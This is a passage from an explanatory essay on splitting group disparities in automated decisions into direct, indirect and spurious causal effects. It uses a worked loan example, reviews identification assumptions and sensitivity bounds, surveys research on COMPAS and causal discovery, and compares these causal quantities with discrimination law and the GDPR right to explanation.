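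If the groups in the loan example were equally large, a linear regression without an interaction term would put the direct effect at 13.7 points, or 49%, regardless of the order in which the analyst made the changes. But the software deducts either 0 or 20 points from an applicant in group 1, depending on income, so the single answer results from omitting the interaction term.

### The four-way decomposition

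The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed dividing the effect into four components, so that nobody has to decide which part absorbs the interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives general formulas for one person. Averaged over a population, for a change from group 0 to group 1, they become:

$$CDE(m^*) = E[Y_{1,m^*} - Y_{0,m^*}]$$

$$INT_{ref}(m^*) = E[Y_{1,M_0} - Y_{0,M_0}] - CDE(m^*)$$

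$$INT_{med} = E[Y_{1,M_1} - Y_{0,M_1}] - E[Y_{1,M_0} - Y_{0,M_0}]$$

$$PIE = E[Y_{0,M_1} - Y_{0,M_0}]$$

Here $m^*$ is a fixed level of the mediator that the analyst picks, and $PIE$, the pure indirect effect, is Pearl's natural indirect effect. The other components are the controlled direct effect, the reference interaction and the mediated interaction. In the loan example, they lower approval by these amounts, in percentage points:

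| Component | Due to | Fixed level: low income | Fixed level: high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Neither mediation nor interaction | 0 | 20 |
| Reference interaction | Interaction only | 16 | -4 |
| Mediated interaction | Both | -6 | -6 |
| Pure indirect effect | Mediation only | 18 | 18 |
| Total | | 28 | 28 |

The mediated interaction here is the 6 points saved because people like Anna escape the deduction when they lose their high income. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, observe that statisticians often treat this component as a nuisance, but argue that it can itself provide important information. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, written for clinical researchers, recommends the four-way method for variables that both mediate an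 effect and interact with its cause, because analyzing mediation and interaction separately can give inaccurate results for such variables.

The other two components that involve the direct route depend on the fixed level, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes as arbitrarily chosen. Some mediators, such as the number of cigarettes a person smokes, have an obvious zero, but income among the bank's applicants does not. With low income as the fixed level, the software's direct effect apart from the interaction is zero, and with high income it is 20 points. The share due to interaction, which is the sum of the two interaction components divided by the gap, is 36% at low income and -36% at high income.

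The fixed level also matters if we subtract the controlled direct effect from the total effect and call the remainder indirect. For the loans, the remainder would be 28 points at low income and 8 at high income. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that when there is an interaction, this remainder has no meaningful causal interpretation.

### When paths oppose each other

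Researchers often summarise a mediation analysis by the share mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. If a factor raises an outcome by 0.4 directly and lowers it by 0.3 through a mediator, the total effect is 0.1. The direct share is then 400% and the mediated share is -300%, which add up to 100% but cannot be read as portions of the total effect.

These percentages are also very sensitive to small errors. If the mediated effect stayed at -0.3 but the direct effect were 0.35 instead of 0.4, the total would be 0.05 and the mediated share -600%. If the direct effect were 0.25, the total would be -0.05 and the mediated share +600%.

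*The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness on design innovation* reports a total effect of 0.347 on designers' competence, with paths of 0.093 and -0.088 through two kinds of motivation. It expresses these paths as 26.8% and -25.5% of the total and explains that they offset each other. A summary that gave only the overall mediated share, about 1.3%, would suggest that motivation hardly mattered.

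The paper on *manymome*, a software package for estimating indirect effects, advises against interpreting the share when the effects differ in sign. The package calculates it only if all the signs agree. Even then, the share is unstable unless the sample is large, and its confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should.

Mahale had planned to rank an AI agent's steps by the share of their effect that ran through later steps, but then constructed a case in which the direct and mediated effects oppose each other. Redrawing a retrieval changes the outcome by -0.10 directly and by +0.40 through the tool call that follows, so the total effect is +0.30 and the mediated share is 133%. The ranking would place this retrieval above a step whose entire effect is mediated. Mahale expects such cases wherever an agent has a checking stage, because a retrieved document can support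 approval and also cause a later check to raise a flag.

He decided to leave the share undefined if the direct effect opposes or exceeds the total effect, or if the total is close to zero, and to report how many steps this excludes. He rejected capping the share at 100% because readers could not then tell opposing paths from pure mediation. In a trial on synthetic data, the exclusions removed 80 steps that had no effect, out of 240, and raised a rank correlation from 0.698 to 0.855.

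However, checking the signs does not determine which order of changes to use. The direct and indirect parts of the loan gap have the same sign in both orders, so both pass the check, but the share mediated is 43% in one order and 64% in the other.

### Which mediators the analyst lists

Even without interaction or opposing paths, the direct effect depends on which variables the analyst puts in the model. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) show this for image classifiers, whose predictions they explain by concepts such as grey hair instead of by pixels. They combine the classifier with a causal model of the concepts and a generator that turns a changed list of concepts into a changed picture. To find out how a concept influences a prediction, they change that concept in the causal model and update the concepts it affects.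 They then generate the corresponding pictures and calculate the probability that the classifier's prediction changes.

Their pictures come from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. One classifier judges whether a person is young. The influence of the concept "young" on its prediction divides differently depending on the list:

| Concepts in the model | Influence of "young" |
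|---|---|
| Young | All direct |
| Young, grey hair, glasses | Partly mediated by hair and glasses |
| Young and every visible feature | All mediated |

The total influence is the same in each case. Bjøru and colleagues therefore call direct influence "not a consistent measure" and prefer to report the total.

This comparison is an argument about causal models, and the researchers did not build all three versions. In practice, the total effect stays the same only if the generator changes only what it should. A generator trained on "young" alone may learn to add grey hair when it ages a face, while one also trained on "grey hair" has to keep the two separate. The researchers checked for unintended changes only by looking at the pictures.

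Their experiments do show how much the listed mediators contributed. These are the probabilities that a change in a concept would change the classifier's answer:

| Change | Affected concepts respond | Other concepts stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Young to old, all young people judged young | 0.972 | 0.966 |
| Young to old, one woman's photograph | 0.121 | 0 |
| Adding make-up, young women judged unattractive | 0.410 | 0.353 |

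Across all the photographs, grey hair and glasses add almost nothing. This is unsurprising, because an old face has other signs of age, such as wrinkles, that the model did not include as concepts. If it had included wrinkles, some of the 0.966 would presumably have counted as mediated. In the woman's photograph, by contrast, the entire effect was mediated, because the classifier still judged her aged face to be young unless the generator also added grey hair or glasses.

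A bank that wanted to report a small direct effect could therefore keep adding mediators, such as credit history, until little of the effect counted as direct, and an opponent could leave them out to report a larger one.

Reporting only the total effect would avoid disagreement over how to divide it, but it would not tell an applicant whether the software treats people with equal incomes differently. Bjøru and colleagues propose matching the causal model to the reader's understanding of how the world works. They also warn against choosing concepts based on what ought to guide the classifier, because such a list could hide unwanted behaviour. These aims can conflict. If the software marks down renters, an applicant who has never thought of renting as relevant to a loan may most need to see it on the list.

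### Which group serves as the comparison

The direct part also depends on the reference group. Suppose the bank also serves a group 2, whose members have the same incomes as group 1 but whom the software treats like group 0. The software approves 50% of group 2 and 40% of group 1. All of this 10-point difference is direct because the two groups have the same incomes. When the same software and the same group 1 were compared with group 0, between 36% and 57% of group 1's disadvantage was direct.

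SHAP feature scores add another possible reference, the model's average prediction. An applicant could therefore receive one explanation that compares her with the average applicant and another that compares her with members of a particular group, and the numbers in the two explanations need not match.

### Different questions, one published answer

These splits arguably do not contradict one another, because they answer different questions. Nguyen and colleagues advise researchers to begin any analysis by choosing the effect that matches their question, whether they want to explain a total effect or ask what would happen under a hypothetical intervention.

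This works well for interventions. A regulator who asks how much of the gap would close if the bank changed its software tomorrow needs the figure of 10 points, and the figure of 16 applies to a different question. The reform determines the order of the changes, so the order is no longer arbitrary.

A question about explanation may not specify the order. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a programme prepares school students for college partly by increasing their self-awareness. To measure the effect through self-awareness, one could compare the programme with a version that leaves self-awareness unchanged. They note that one could also compare no programme with a version that works only through self-awareness. Both comparisons fit the phrase "the effect through self-awareness", but for the loans, the corresponding comparisons for income give 12 and 18 points. Someone who asks only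 how much of the gap is due to income has not said which comparison they mean.

The reply also assumes that the reader knows which question the analyst answered. A bank that has calculated both orders can publish the one with the smaller direct part, and a customer who reads "36% direct" cannot know that 57% was equally correct. Mahale argues similarly that a provider of AI agents has to state which question its attribution answers, because blame for the same outcome can be assigned to different steps under two defensible rules.

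If a lender names the question, an expert knows which other figures to ask for, but most applicants would not know that there were any. For the loans, the bank could publish the four approval rates used in all the splits (68%, 50%, 52% and 40%), and a reader could calculate every row of the first table above from them. With four mediators, as in the study of New York mortgages, there would be 32 rates, too many for a letter to an applicant. In that case, a regulator could set the order, mediators and reference group for every lender before anyone has seen the results. Lenders could then no longer pick the most flattering split, although the required one would still be only one of several correct answers.

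## Whether the numbers can be checked

The bank's records contain only two of the four approval rates it could publish, 68% for group 0 and 40% for group 1. The other two are for combinations of group and file contents that never occurred, but someone with access to the software can find them by rerunning old applications. Changing only the group entry in group 0's files lowers approval from 68% to 52%. The same change in group 1's files raises approval from 40% to 50%.

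These reruns confirm the direct part of the gap in both orders, 16 and 10 points. They work because a group 0 file already contains the applicant's income in group 0, so nobody has to guess it. The rest of the gap, 12 or 18 points, comes from the groups' different incomes, but the reruns can't show that group membership caused this difference. If group 1 earned less only because its members were younger, every rerun would give the same result, but the rest of the gap would be spurious instead of indirect.

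A decomposition combines claims about how the software responds to its inputs with claims about how those inputs arise in the world. Anyone with access to the software can test the first kind by running it. The second kind rests on a causal graph and on data about people. Without access, as in the study of New York mortgages, even the direct effect is an estimate.

### What the estimates assume

Analysts usually make five assumptions to estimate natural effects from records alone. In the table, $C$ stands for recorded background characteristics such as age, and $\perp$ means "is independent of".

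| Assumption | In symbols | For the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | $Y = Y_{x,m}$ if $X=x$ and $M=m$ | A high earner gets the same decision as if someone had set his or her income at that level |
| Positivity | $P(x \mid c) > 0$ and $P(m \mid x,c) > 0$ | Both groups include high and low earners of every age |
| No confounding of the group | $(Y_{x,m}, M_x) \perp X \mid C$ | Among people of the same age, no outside factor is linked to group membership and also affects income or the decision |
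| No confounding of the mediator | $Y_{x,m} \perp M \mid X, C$ | Among people of the same group and age, no omitted factor affects both income and the decision |
| Cross-world independence | $Y_{x,m} \perp M_{x'} \mid C$ | The income a person would have in group 0 reveals nothing about how the bank would treat that person in group 1 at a given income |

Records can show whether positivity holds. Consistency is harder to judge because it depends on how a person's income changes. If the bank trusts a salary more than rent from a lodger, a high income has no single effect on the decision. The statisticians James Robins and Thomas Richardson require "reasonable agreement" about the "closest possible world" in which the mediator has a different value, as quoted in *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects when setting the mediator to specific values is not feasible* (2015).

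Confounding of a mediator such as income is a smaller problem when software makes the decision than when a person does. A loan officer may respond to an applicant's accent or clothes, which nobody writes down. A program responds only to its inputs, so an analyst can adjust for every factor that could affect both income and the decision, but only with access to all of the inputs, which an outsider may not have.

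### The cross-world dispute

Cross-world independence concerns the relationship between a person's treatment in group 1 and the same person's income in group 0, and nobody can observe both. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes a trial that Robins and Greenland said would be needed to do so. Researchers would observe a person under one condition, restore everything to its earlier state, and observe the same person under the other. This might nearly be possible for a short-acting headache drug, but a person can't live through a career in one group and then start again in the other.

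Assigning the mediator by lottery doesn't test the assumption either. Miles (2022) points out in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that a lottery would enforce the independence but hide the factor's effect on the mediator. If researchers assigned incomes at random, they could no longer see how group membership affects income.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) roughly divides the field into "skeptics" and "advocates". Skeptics such as Robins and Richardson object to conclusions that depend on an assumption no experiment could enforce or refute. Their preferred model makes assumptions about only one condition at a time. Pearl's model assumes that the unobserved factors behind each variable are independent of those behind the others, which implies cross-world independence. Both camps can draw the same graph, so a reader can't tell from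 it which assumptions the analyst has made.

Andrews and Didelez show how cross-world independence can fail while the other assumptions hold. In their hypothetical study, knee replacement affects quality of life partly through walking speed. A genetic marker damages the knee and slows people down, but an artificial knee removes this effect. The marker also worsens scarring after surgery, which lowers quality of life. Because the marker affects only walking speed without surgery and only scarring with it, a researcher looking for an ordinary confounder within either group would find none. But people who would have walked slowly without surgery are more likely to carry the marker, and so to scar badly after surgery.

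A defender of Pearl's model can reply that the marker is a common cause of walking speed and quality of life, so the analyst should have put it in the graph. This is fair, but it requires the analyst to know about a factor that neither group's data would reveal. Defenders also value natural effects because they divide the total effect whatever the shape of the equations. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (Liu, Williams and colleagues, 2025) adds that it is agreed that these effects can be interpreted as mechanisms.

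The loan example shows how much can depend on the assumption. In group 0, 80% of people would have a high income. If the software treated everyone as a high earner from group 1, it would approve 60%. If these two facts about a person are independent, both hold for 48% of people, but otherwise both could hold for anywhere from 40% to 60%. At low income, the corresponding share is 4% under independence and otherwise anywhere from 0% to 20%. In general, with $p_m$ for the share of group 0 with income $m$ and $q_m$ for group 1's approval rate at that income,

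$$\sum_m \max(0,\; p_m + q_m - 1) \;\le\; E[Y_{1,M_0}] \;\le\; \sum_m \min(p_m,\, q_m)$$

This is part of a formula from Robins and Richardson that Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting. For the loans, it gives a range of 40% to 80% rather than a single 52%. Subtracting group 0's actual rate of 68% gives a direct effect between -28 and +12 points. So unless we assume cross-world independence, the records are compatible both with software that directly causes the whole gap and with software that favours group 1.

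A weaker assumption can narrow the range. If a higher income never causes anyone to be refused a loan, the direct effect lies between -28 and -8 points, so it is negative. Rerunning the group 0 files would replace the range with a single number.

Robins and Richardson also proposed splitting the factor into two components, one that affects only the mediator and one that affects only the outcome. According to *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025), the resulting effects need assumptions about only one condition at a time if the factor can be split this way. The split is realistic for software. A person's group in the labour market affects their income, while the group entered on the form affects the decision, and an auditor can change the entry alone. The split is harder to imagine when a loan officer meets the applicant.

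### When the group affects a confounder

Suppose group membership affects schooling, and schooling affects both income and the bank's decision. To calculate the natural direct effect, the analyst has to combine the schooling a person would have in group 1, which affects the decision, with the income that would follow from the same person's schooling in group 0. The person's schooling in either group would depend on the same unobserved circumstances, but the records contain their schooling in only one. Andrews and Didelez explain that the effect can't be determined in general, even if the bank records schooling and Pearl's model is correct.

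Liu and colleagues call such confounders pervasive in scientific applications. They cite a test that can confirm that a particular variable is one but can't rule out unmeasured ones. The analyst could avoid the problem by treating schooling and income as a single mediator, but wouldn't learn how much of the effect runs through income alone.

Interventional effects, which the mortgage study used, avoid it by drawing incomes at random. With $G_0$ and $G_1$ for incomes drawn from those that people with the same background would have in group 0 and group 1, the indirect effect is

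$$E[Y_{1,G_1}] - E[Y_{1,G_0}]$$

Estimating interventional effects requires no cross-world assumption, and it allows for confounders like schooling if the analyst has measured them. *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects and Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* (2024) notes that interventional and natural effects are equal whenever cross-world independence holds. When that independence fails, the interventional direct and indirect effects don't add up to the ordinary total effect. Their sum instead compares two populations whose incomes are assigned at random.

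Miles argues that an indirect effect should be zero if no individual has one, and that interventional effects can fail this test. In an invented example of this failure, half the people would finish school whichever group they were in, and the other half only if they were in group 0. Finishing school raises the chance of a high income from 0.2 to 0.8, and group membership affects income in no other way. The bank judges members of group 1 who finished school by their income, approving those with high incomes, and judges everyone else only by their collateral.

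People who would finish school in either group have the same income in both. The others may earn less in group 1, but the bank never looks at their income, so nobody loses a loan because group membership lowered their income. But the interventional effect compares incomes drawn from group 1, of which 50% are high, with incomes drawn from group 0, of which 80% are high. For the half of group 1 who finished school, approval falls from 80% to 50%, so the indirect effect across the whole group is -15 points. An analyst with perfect records would calculate this figure correctly but could mistake it for evidence that income mediated refusals.

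Miles considers stronger assumptions that would rule out such cases, but under most of them the natural effect can be estimated too, so the interventional effect loses its main advantage. The interventional effect can still describe a policy that changes the distribution of incomes. Liu and colleagues review newer definitions that randomise only the troublesome confounder, here schooling. The resulting effects are zero for a path that affects nobody, and they add up to the ordinary total effect.

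The dispute affects how to read the mortgage study, in which Rajamanickam calls his interventional direct effect a conservative lower bound on the natural one, provided that greater financial distress never helps an applicant. In the loan example, the natural direct effect on refusals can be as low as 8 points under the same condition, while the interventional effect is 16, so the interventional effect is not always a lower bound. Rajamanickam's proof uses an inequality that doesn't follow from the condition.

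### Ranges for a criminal risk score

If the assumptions are too weak to determine a single value, researchers can report all or most of the values that remain possible. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) did this for the COMPAS risk scores in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. They used data that the news organisation ProPublica published and reduced each variable to two values, for example by counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high.

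An algorithm inferred which causal graphs fit the data, and the researchers used background knowledge to choose one, allowing for hidden common causes. A second algorithm then sampled 4,000 causal models that fit the graph and the records, and calculated the effects in each. These are the middle 95% of the results, as contributions to the gap in high scores, in percentage points:

| Change | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
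|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other to African-American | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | -20.2 | -45.1 to -3.3 | -11.1 to -3.5 | -26.1 to 31.6 |
| Female to male | 6.3 | 0 | -2.0 to 16.6 | -12.8 to 15.2 |

The narrow range for race, only about 4 points wide, is misleading because the chosen graph contains no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero before any calculation, and the spurious effect has to equal the whole gap. Edström and colleagues drew a direct path from race to the same score. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another discovery algorithm could produce a different graph.

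The ranges for age are much wider, at 42 points for the direct part and 58 for the spurious part. Rho and colleagues conclude that being over 30 directly lowers the score, but the evidence for this is weak. Another range they give for the direct effect runs from -23.5 to 0.1 points, and a version averaged over everyone runs from -0.4 to 9.8, mostly in the opposite direction.

A wide range can still settle a dispute if it excludes what one side claims. If someone argued that men's criminal records raise their rate of high scores by 30 points compared with women's, the range of -2.0 to 16.6 would count against that claim, provided the graph is right. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true values of all three effects. But a 95% range may not contain the true value, because it leaves out some models that fit the data, and how many it leaves out depends on how the algorithm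 samples them.

For some questions, a range rules out very little. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI agent that chooses actions using an internal model of the world, and ask what that model implies about how a person's outcome would change if the person belonged to another group. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.7 for the person's group, the implied change could be anything from -0.7 to 0.3. The range is always 1 wide and includes zero, so someone who only observes the agent's behaviour can't establish whether its internal model represents a decision as fair. This result concerns the agent's internal model, and an observer may still be able to measure the decision's real effects.

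### Hidden factors and wrong graphs

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how much a hidden factor of a given strength could change the result. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) does this for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The analyst states how strong the hidden confounding might be and obtains upper and lower limits for each effect. The limits are certain to contain the true effect only if the stated strength is large enough, and the data can't show whether it is.

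Rajamanickam's figure of 1.68, the strength at which a hidden factor could explain away his direct effect, is known as an E-value. If $R$ is the direct effect expressed as a ratio of denial risks, the E-value is

$$R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

His figure corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.2. He considers a result robust if its E-value is well above 2. At the lower end of his interval for the direct effect, 0.1 points, the E-value is only about 1.1, so a very weak hidden factor would be enough to explain it away.

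These calculations take the graph as given, but a wrong graph can change the results more than a hidden factor. Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, tried five ways of finding a graph for the same census data on 48,842 people. Two used statistical tests or scores, and three asked the language model GPT-4 which variables cause which. The resulting effects of age, sex and race on salary were:

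| Source of the graph | Indirect paths | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC, a statistical method | 32 | 0.199 | 0.187 | 0.386 |
| GES, a statistical method | 5 | 0.207 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| GPT-4, asked about every pair | 401 | 0.244 | 0.146 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4, asked about one variable at a time | 11 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Zanna and Sano's method, GPT-4 plus statistics | 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 |

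The direct share is 52% with the PC graph and 96% with the GES graph, and two of the GPT-4 graphs imply almost no effect. At most one of these totals can be correct, but the comparison can't show which method is right because nobody knows the true graph for these data.

Zanna and Sano also tested the methods on a medical network with 25 known arrows. Their method did best, proposing 20 arrows, of which about 12 were correct. Asking GPT-4 about every pair of variables produced 97 arrows, of which about 14 were correct. Even the best result is optimistic, because the researchers tuned their method over 1,000 trials by comparing its graphs with the true one, which an auditor of real decisions couldn't do. On a larger network with 770 arrows, the method found fewer than 8% of them. Models newer than GPT-4 may do better, but a plausible answer from a language model would still need independent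 evidence.

Data can contradict a graph only where the graph leaves out an arrow. If a graph has no arrow between age and income and no other path that connects them, the two should be unrelated in the records, and anyone with the records can check this. The graph in the loan example has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it fits any pattern of approvals and incomes. It would fit the records equally well if the arrow between group and income were reversed. We reject the reversed arrow because we know from outside the data that income doesn't determine someone's group.

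### What each party can verify

For a fully automated loan decision, the applicant, an outside auditor and the developer can check different claims:

| Claim | Applicant | Outside auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file is accurate | Yes, for her own file | For a sample, with documents | For a sample, with documents |
| Changing the group entry changes the decision | Only if someone reruns her file | Yes, with access to the software | Yes |
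| The analysis includes every input the software uses | No | Only if the developer discloses them | Yes |
| The records fit the arrows missing from the graph | No | Yes, with the records | Yes, with the records |
| Group membership lowered incomes by the stated amount | No | Only under untestable assumptions | Only under untestable assumptions |

The developer can verify more about the software than anyone else can. Besides rerunning applications, the developer can overwrite a language model's activations or, with suitable logs, replay an AI agent's run. These checks don't show why applicants in one group earn less than those in the other. To explain that, the developer needs the same kinds of data and assumptions as everyone else.

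An auditor with access to the system can repeat the developer's tests, but must check that the version tested is the one that made the decisions. An auditor with only the records can recalculate the rates, try other plausible causal graphs, and report how wide the range of estimates becomes without the assumption of cross-world independence. If the developer withholds some inputs, the auditor may miss a confounder that the developer could have adjusted for.

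Anna, who was refused with a low income, can check whether the income in her file is correct and ask for a rerun with only the group entry changed. The rerun would rule out the direct path as the reason for her refusal, which the bank's records alone can't do. For Ben, the high earner, a rerun would confirm that path. Anna can't learn from either rerun whether she would have earned more in group 0. She may know relevant things about her schooling or employers that the bank never recorded, but she can't observe the career she would have had.

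## Which purposes the decompositions serve, and what the law asks for

How much a rerun would help Anna or Ben depends on what they want to do next. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that an explanation has to suit its context. After a car theft, an engineer may want to know what force broke the window, while the thief's friend wants to know the motive. Taylor also holds that we can partly explain an event by naming factors without which it would not have happened. A refusal usually has several such factors, and which of them matters depends on the purpose:

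| Purpose | Question | What answers it | What misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision as discriminatory | Would the software have decided differently if only the group entry had changed? | The direct effect for this applicant's file | The average direct effect, or the applicant's total effect |
| Obtaining a different decision | What can the applicant change, and would it be enough? | The total effect of that change, with its consequences | The effect of one input with the others fixed |
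| Auditing an institution | How does the gap between groups arise? | The gap split into direct, indirect and spurious parts | One applicant's explanation, or the size of the gap alone |
| Repairing a model | Which change to the program would correct its output? | The effect of making that change and running the program | Scores that credit causes outside the program |
| Assigning responsibility | Whose action brought about this outcome? | The actual cause, with the comparison stated | Average effects |

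### Contesting a decision or obtaining a different one

Ben's rerun is good evidence for a complaint, because the software would have approved the same file in group 0. The average direct effect of -16 points is weaker evidence, since it is the same for Anna, whom the deduction did not affect. Anna's total effect is also misleading, because although she would have received the loan in group 0, the software treated her like any other low earner, so a complaint of direct discrimination against the bank would probably fail.

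Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, objects that methods such as Shapley values only approximate a complex model and are too unreliable for contesting decisions. He would limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough to read. His objection applies more to feature scores than to reruns, which show what the program does with the altered file. But a rerun tests only the alteration someone chose, and the bank may choose one that makes it look good.

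An applicant may also accept the causal account but dispute whether the factor should count. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) imagines an explanation in which being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. The applicant still doesn't know why the lender is allowed to consider age. Górski therefore argues that a right to explanation should include a legal justification, which no causal quantity can supply.

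An applicant who wants a different decision usually gets a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar file that the software would have approved. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save it, which takes two years. By then she will be 34 with a higher income, and the software may treat her new file differently from the one in the explanation.

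Changing one feature can change others downstream, a problem on which Günther and colleagues cite work by Karimi and others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings, both in thousands, reaches 100. An applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 10 scores 80. If her savings stayed fixed, she would need an income of 80. But if she saves half of any extra income before reapplying, an income of 70 is enough, because 70 + 2 × 15 = 100. The raise from 60 to 70 has a direct effect of 10 points and a total effect of 20. Downstream changes can also lower her score. If she had to change jobs to get the raise, and the bank deducted 15 points from people new to their job, she would reach only 85.

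Günther and colleagues propose that lenders attach an explanation card that states when the advice holds. Their sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutsche Marks. The advice still holds if she saves more, but only as long as she does not open a checking account. The lender can work out such warnings from the program alone. The card does not cover whether people who start saving also tend to open checking accounts, which is a causal question about people.

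Applicants can't learn what to do from either part of the group's effect, because they can't change their group. Anna would get the loan with a high income even in group 1, so she would have to raise her income, although it is low because of her group. Ben already has a high income, so he would need to improve the rest of his file, or the bank would have to stop the deduction.

### Auditing, repairing and assigning responsibility

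Taylor notes that people need to know how a system applies its criteria across the population to judge whether it is fair. A lender is unfair if it requires a higher salary from one applicant than from another for the same credit, but neither applicant could learn this from the explanation they receive. An auditor can use the causal explanation formula to find out whether such differences add up to a gap between groups.

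Taylor doubts that opaque systems can supply the explanations people want, and recommends judging them by their outcomes. Judging by outcomes alone has the advantage of requiring no causal graph, but it can miss a direct effect that other paths offset, as in one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations.

The auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, but European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes such data somewhat easier to use. It gives more companies, including those that only use an AI system, a legal basis for processing the data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

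Engineers who want to repair a model need to know what the program does when they change something in it. SHAP scores can mislead them even though they concern only the program. Günther and colleagues took a model that predicts disease and plotted the SHAP scores for age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The scores rose with age, suggesting that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient at an older age. When the researchers changed only the patient's age and reran the model, the predicted risk fell.

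This can happen because a change in age may also change the other features' scores, which count towards the prediction. The plot would be correct for an additive model, in which each input contributes separately. Günther and colleagues show how close a model comes to being additive among similar patients. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest variance that remains in any feature's scores once that feature's value is known. An additive model then approximates the original one with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. For 10 features and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001, this limit is 0.01, so the typical error could be as large as 0.1. That is large for a predicted probability, so the limit is weak even when the scores are quite stable. An engineer can avoid the problem by changing the input and rerunning the program.

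To establish responsibility, lawyers often ask whether the harm would have occurred but for a certain fact. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) distinguishes two versions of this test. The first is whether the outcome would have been different without a factor such as the applicant's address. The second, which the paper describes as emerging in disputes over AI, is whether a person would have decided differently without the AI's output.

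The two versions can disagree. Suppose an employee follows the software in refusing Ben a loan, but would have refused him anyway out of prejudice against his group. Removing the software would not change the refusal, so under that version the software is not to blame. The discrimination is still visible under the other version, because Ben would get the loan if his group were changed.

Binkyte and colleagues suggest examining the company's earlier decisions. They argue that if these already depended on the sensitive attribute, one can conclude that the decision would have been the same without the algorithm. Earlier decisions can show that the company had a discriminatory practice, but not what this employee would have done in Ben's case, for the same reason that average effects could not distinguish Ben from Anna.

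### Where discrimination law draws its lines

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, in which someone is worse off because a decision-maker acted on a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule excludes one group more often without adequate justification. European lawyers similarly separate direct from indirect discrimination. These legal categories are not equivalent to the direct and indirect effects in mediation analysis.

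Binkyte and colleagues come close to doing so. In their hiring example, a candidate's political belief affects the decision in three ways: directly, through home address, and through community service. They regard the direct effect as discriminatory in every case. Address is a proxy, because an employer cannot justify choosing people by where they live, while community service is an explaining variable, because it may show who suits the job.

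When a decision uses a proxy, disparate treatment or direct discrimination in law may not correspond to a direct effect in a causal graph. If a bank uses postal codes in order to exclude a group, a court may find disparate treatment because the bank acts on group membership, but the effect in the graph is indirect because it runs through neighbourhood. European law likewise treats refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, although pregnancy would be a mediator in a graph. Conversely, a program can have a direct effect that nobody intended, whereas American claims of disparate treatment usually depend on intent.

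Disparate impact does not match the indirect effect either, because it can include the spurious part of a gap. In Zhang and Bareinboim's hiring example, education affected both religion and hiring, so the whole gap was spurious. Binkyte and colleagues would not count such a gap as discrimination, but a rejected religious applicant could still challenge the education requirement. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer's high-school diploma requirement without dividing the gap by causal path. The Court ruled this way because the requirement excluded Black applicants disproportionately and the employer had not shown that it was related to the job.

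Even if the whole gap runs through income, the bank has to justify how it weighs income, and a court may consider whether another rule would serve the business equally well while excluding fewer people. To answer that question, an expert would estimate what would happen if the bank replaced the rule. Decomposing the present gap does not provide that estimate.

Binkyte and colleagues propose that a path with several mediators is acceptable if at least one of them is an explaining variable. This seems too lenient. Suppose that people who do community service tend to move to the districts they serve, and that an employer selects candidates by address alone. If community service is an explaining variable, the rule would excuse the employer because community service lies on the path, even though the employer never considered it.

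Binkyte and colleagues are more cautious about using a Harvard degree as an explaining variable between ethnicity and hiring. If past discrimination and poverty have kept an entire group from obtaining the degree, an analyst has nobody to compare with the other group's graduates, so the estimate fails where the exclusion is most complete. They recommend asking whether the job really requires that degree. The legal question of whether the requirement is justified also remains.

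### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

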